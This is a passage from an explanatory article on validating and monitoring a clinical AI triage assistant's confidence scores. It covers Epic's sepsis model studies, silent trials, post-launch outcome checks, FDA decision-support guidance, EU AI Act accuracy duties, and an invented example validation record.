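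Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributes the gap to the choice of outcome. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal agencies and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. An alert is of little use if it arrives after a clinician has ordered antibiotics, though Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

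Later tests broadly confirmed the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and reported an average AUROC of 0.65. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across sites, so a hospital could not have reliably predicted its own result even from an independent test elsewhere.

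Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

The new version is clearly better, but the same score still means different things at different sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would have to respond to scores of 14 or more at Michigan and 37 or more at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would catch fewer than 60%. The article gives exact figures for discrimination but presents calibration only in supplementary plots, so its main results don't show whether a score of 30 means a 30% risk.

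### Freezing the configuration

Before testing the assistant, the hypothetical hospital should lock everything that can change the score: the model version, prompt, guideline library, tools, reasoning setting and correction formula. Kim and Kang's checklist covers most of the details the hospital should record.

The choice of model alone can make a large difference. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models on the same Greek patients. Agreement with the physicians' triage levels, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily, was about 0.47 for the two best models but below 0.2 for GPT-5 Instant. If a supplier can replace the model without notice, the hospital can't know whether its test results still apply, so the contract should guarantee a fixed version. Guidelines have to change as medicine does, but the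 hospital can treat each update of the guideline library as a new configuration.

### Running the score silently

The next step is a silent trial, in which the assistant processes real patients as they arrive but staff don't see its labels or scores. *The silent trial* (2022) describes such a trial for a model that detects a blocked kidney in infants. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for this, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

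A silent trial can also reveal that the past cases were unrepresentative. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running medical models in live records, warns about test sets that exclude patients based on information that wasn't available at the time of the prediction. For example, a hospital might exclude everyone who walked out before seeing a doctor, but the nurse at the front desk can't know which patients will do that.

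*Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* reports that silent trials of systems that predict deterioration lasted from two weeks to ten months, averaging 4.4 months. The invented hospital needs about 9,400 arrivals to estimate precisely how accurate its top-scored labels from memory are, which would take about three months at 100 arrivals a day.

Clinicians need to judge only some of the 9,400 cases. For the top score, they could judge all of the roughly 940 labels made from memory and a random 200 of the roughly 2,800 based on a guideline. Each of those 200 would count 14 times in the hospital's calculation of overall accuracy. The lower scores need their own random samples.

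Silent trials most often neglect the step of judging outcomes. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 trials and found that nearly all reported measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians established on site. The review found no formal guidelines for running them. In the United States, silent trials usually qualify for a faster ethics review, but *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that the ethics board must still decide whether the system is a medical device.

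### Comparing results and deciding when to show no score

After the silent trial, the hospital compares scores with outcomes for each reasoning path and for patient groups, such as people over 80 or those who need an interpreter. It should choose a few groups in advance, as with the paths, and report the number of cases beside each result.

It also has to decide when the software should show no score. Reasonable conditions include a missing blood pressure reading, a patient younger than anyone in the test, a path with too few known outcomes, and any configuration other than the tested one.

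Epic advises ignoring its second sepsis model's scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the sepsis criteria during that hour without a blood count, so they never had a reliable score in time. Wong and colleagues excluded them from the accuracy figures. The hospital should report such patients separately, since withholding scores from difficult cases can make the remaining scores look better. A clinician should assess patients without a score, so that nobody takes a missing score to mean low risk.

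If the score passes these checks, the hospital can launch it with a small group of staff. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which proposes similar stages for choosing heart drugs, recommends studying automation bias, overrides and withheld predictions at this stage. A silent trial can't test these reactions because staff don't see the score.

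### What the hospital can learn after launch

The log can show a change in the mix of reasoning paths within a week. With 100 arrivals a day, the assistant would give about 280 top-scored labels a week, roughly 70 of them from memory. If the share from memory rose from 25% to 40%, the number from memory would rise to about 112 a week, a far larger increase than chance would explain.

Checking outcomes would reveal the same problem much later. The hospital would need to judge about 560 labels to have an 80% chance of detecting the resulting drop in accuracy, from 88% to about 84%. If its clinicians judge 100 labels a month, this would take almost six months.

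But the mix can change for a harmless reason, such as a brief outage of the guideline library. It can also stay at 25% while accuracy falls because a guideline has gone out of date.

Clinicians' overrides also arrive quickly, but they are hard to interpret. Suppose 48 of 400 top-scored labels are wrong and staff override 40 of the 400. The override rate is 10% whether staff caught 40 of the errors or caught only five, missed 43 and rejected 35 correct labels. A falling rate may mean that the assistant has improved or that staff have stopped checking. The hospital therefore needs outcomes for samples of both accepted and overridden labels.

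Outcomes are the best evidence, but they can mislead once the assistant prompts treatment that prevents the emergencies it predicted. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When a model's alerts raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, the share of alerts that appeared correct was about 65% lower than the true share, although the model had not changed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* adds that worse discrimination after launch can be a sign that a model is helping patients.

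Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis partly by orders for antibiotics and cultures, and they caution that alerts may have inflated the model's measured accuracy by prompting some of those orders. The invented hospital has the same problem because its definition of an emergency includes certain treatments. The clinicians who judge the outcomes should decide whether each patient needed the treatment, instead of counting everyone who received it.

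Treatment should distort the accuracy of "can wait" labels less. Ansari and colleagues prove that treatment does not distort the accuracy of negative predictions if a model influences care only through its alerts. That condition holds only partly in triage, because a nurse who trusts a "can wait" label may order fewer tests. The hospital therefore still has to investigate a random sample of these patients.

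### Revalidating after a change

After any change to the configuration, the hospital should rerun its past cases, examine the patients whose label or score changed, and refit the correction. It can then run the new version in the background while the old one stays in use. The hospitals in the sepsis study instead used the new model for alerts and kept calculating the old model's scores in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients.

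Scores can also become inaccurate even when the software stays the same. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) explains that patients, treatments and ways of recording data change, so every model eventually goes out of date. A hospital could require a full revalidation every 12 months, even if the configuration has not changed.

Few organisations seem to do this. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) reports that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models, so it is unclear how well a procedure like this works in routine care.

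### The FDA's guidance

In the United States, software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a medical device if it meets four legal criteria. The Food and Drug Administration explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on 29 January. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's judgment without replacing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

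For that review, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the intended users and patients, the required inputs, the development method and the data. The description should include validation results and limits, such as patient groups in which the software is untested or its performance varies widely. The output should also identify missing or unexpected patient information. A score of "95%" alone gives the nurse none of this, whereas a note that the assistant found no matching guideline would give her at least part of the basis.

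Better explanations would probably not exempt the triage assistant from regulation. The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the review criterion, because professionals are unlikely to have enough time to check the recommendation. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, which includes failing to act when the software gives no prompt. The guidance's examples of medical devices include sepsis alarms and software that advises whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre, which are very similar to an assistant that sorts emergency patients.

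The FDA's guidance discusses predictions of a patient's risk, but not scores for the chance that an answer is correct. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for a tool that predicts future heart disease and stroke from data such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it will regulate the same tool if it predicts an event within 24 hours. Estimates of the risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant can also be exempt from enforcement, but predictions of death in hospital that guide immediate care can't. The distinctions depend on urgency and the type of data, not on whether the probabilities are accurate.

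### The EU AI Act

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act bear directly on a score displayed by a system the Act classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and override its output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life. The European Commission's *Article 15* explains that suppliers must declare in the instructions the accuracy level and the measures they used.

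These obligations do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act and postponed them. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Annex III names triage systems for emergency patients, and Annex I includes the law on medical devices. The assistant could fall under both, so the hospital and its supplier should plan for the earlier date.

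Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a system already on the market before its deadline can avoid the new obligations as long as its design stays the same. This exemption may not last long for a language-model assistant, because replacing the model could count as a significant design change.

Neither the FDA's guidance nor Articles 13 to 15 of the AI Act specifically require evidence that a displayed confidence score is calibrated. The guidance mainly covers which software counts as a medical device, so the FDA could still ask for such evidence when it reviews one. Under the AI Act, a supplier could declare an accuracy of 76% without stating whether labels with a score of 95% are right 95% of the time.

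A regulator might still object to an inaccurate score. Recital 74 of the Act urges suppliers to describe performance in a way that is "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements" (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*). Recitals help to interpret a law but don't create duties of their own. A European standard on accuracy and robustness may be more specific, but Spain's AI agency, AESIA, lists it as still in development.

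### TRIPOD-LLM and the validation record

Researchers who publish a test of a medical language model can use TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist of what to report. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* describes it as covering the development and evaluation of language models. A study can follow the checklist closely and still report a badly calibrated score.

Many studies leave out details, such as the prompt, that another hospital would need to reproduce the confidence scores. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) applied TRIPOD-LLM to research on kidney disease and found that studies often omitted how they had set up and prompted the model. In *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (2026), none of the eight studies reported its prompts in full,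 and only one mentioned TRIPOD-LLM.

The hospital can keep a one-page record for its own use. This invented example describes the assistant after the test on past cases but before the silent trial.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Ready for a silent trial. Staff do not see the labels or scores. |
| Meaning of the score | The chance that the label is correct, not the chance of a disease |
| Configuration | Model version 3.1, prompt of 2 March, guideline library of 1 March, medium reasoning, one run per patient |
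| Definition of an emergency | Within 72 hours: death, emergency surgery, unexpected intensive care, or need for a treatment on the agreed list |
| Judging of outcomes | Two clinicians who do not see the label or score; a third settles disagreements |
| Test cases | 1,000 past arrivals, all with known outcomes |
| Original scores | Accuracy 76%, average score 82%, ECE 0.060, Brier score 0.175, AUROC 0.66 |
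| Top score, guideline retrieved | 285 of 300 correct: 95%, margin of error 2.5 points |
| Top score, answered from memory | 67 of 100 correct: 67%, margin of error 9 points |
| Correction | 0.95 stays the same with a guideline and becomes 0.67 from memory; 0.80 becomes 0.72; 0.60 stays the same |
| Corrected scores | Brier score 0.165, AUROC 0.69, measured on the cases used to fit the correction |
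| Not yet tested | Separate accuracy for "can wait" and "emergency", patient groups, live patients, effect on nurses' decisions |
| Proposed review rule | A clinician checks every "can wait" label with a corrected score of 0.90 or less, counting a missed emergency as ten reviews |
| No score if | Vital signs are missing, the patient is under 18, the path has fewer than 100 known outcomes, or the configuration has changed |
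| Weekly checks after launch | Overrides, and the share of top-scored labels from memory; investigate if the share exceeds 33% |
| Monthly checks after launch | Outcomes for 100 randomly chosen top-scored labels, plus samples of lower-scored and overridden labels |
| Valid until | Any change of configuration, or 12 months after the test |
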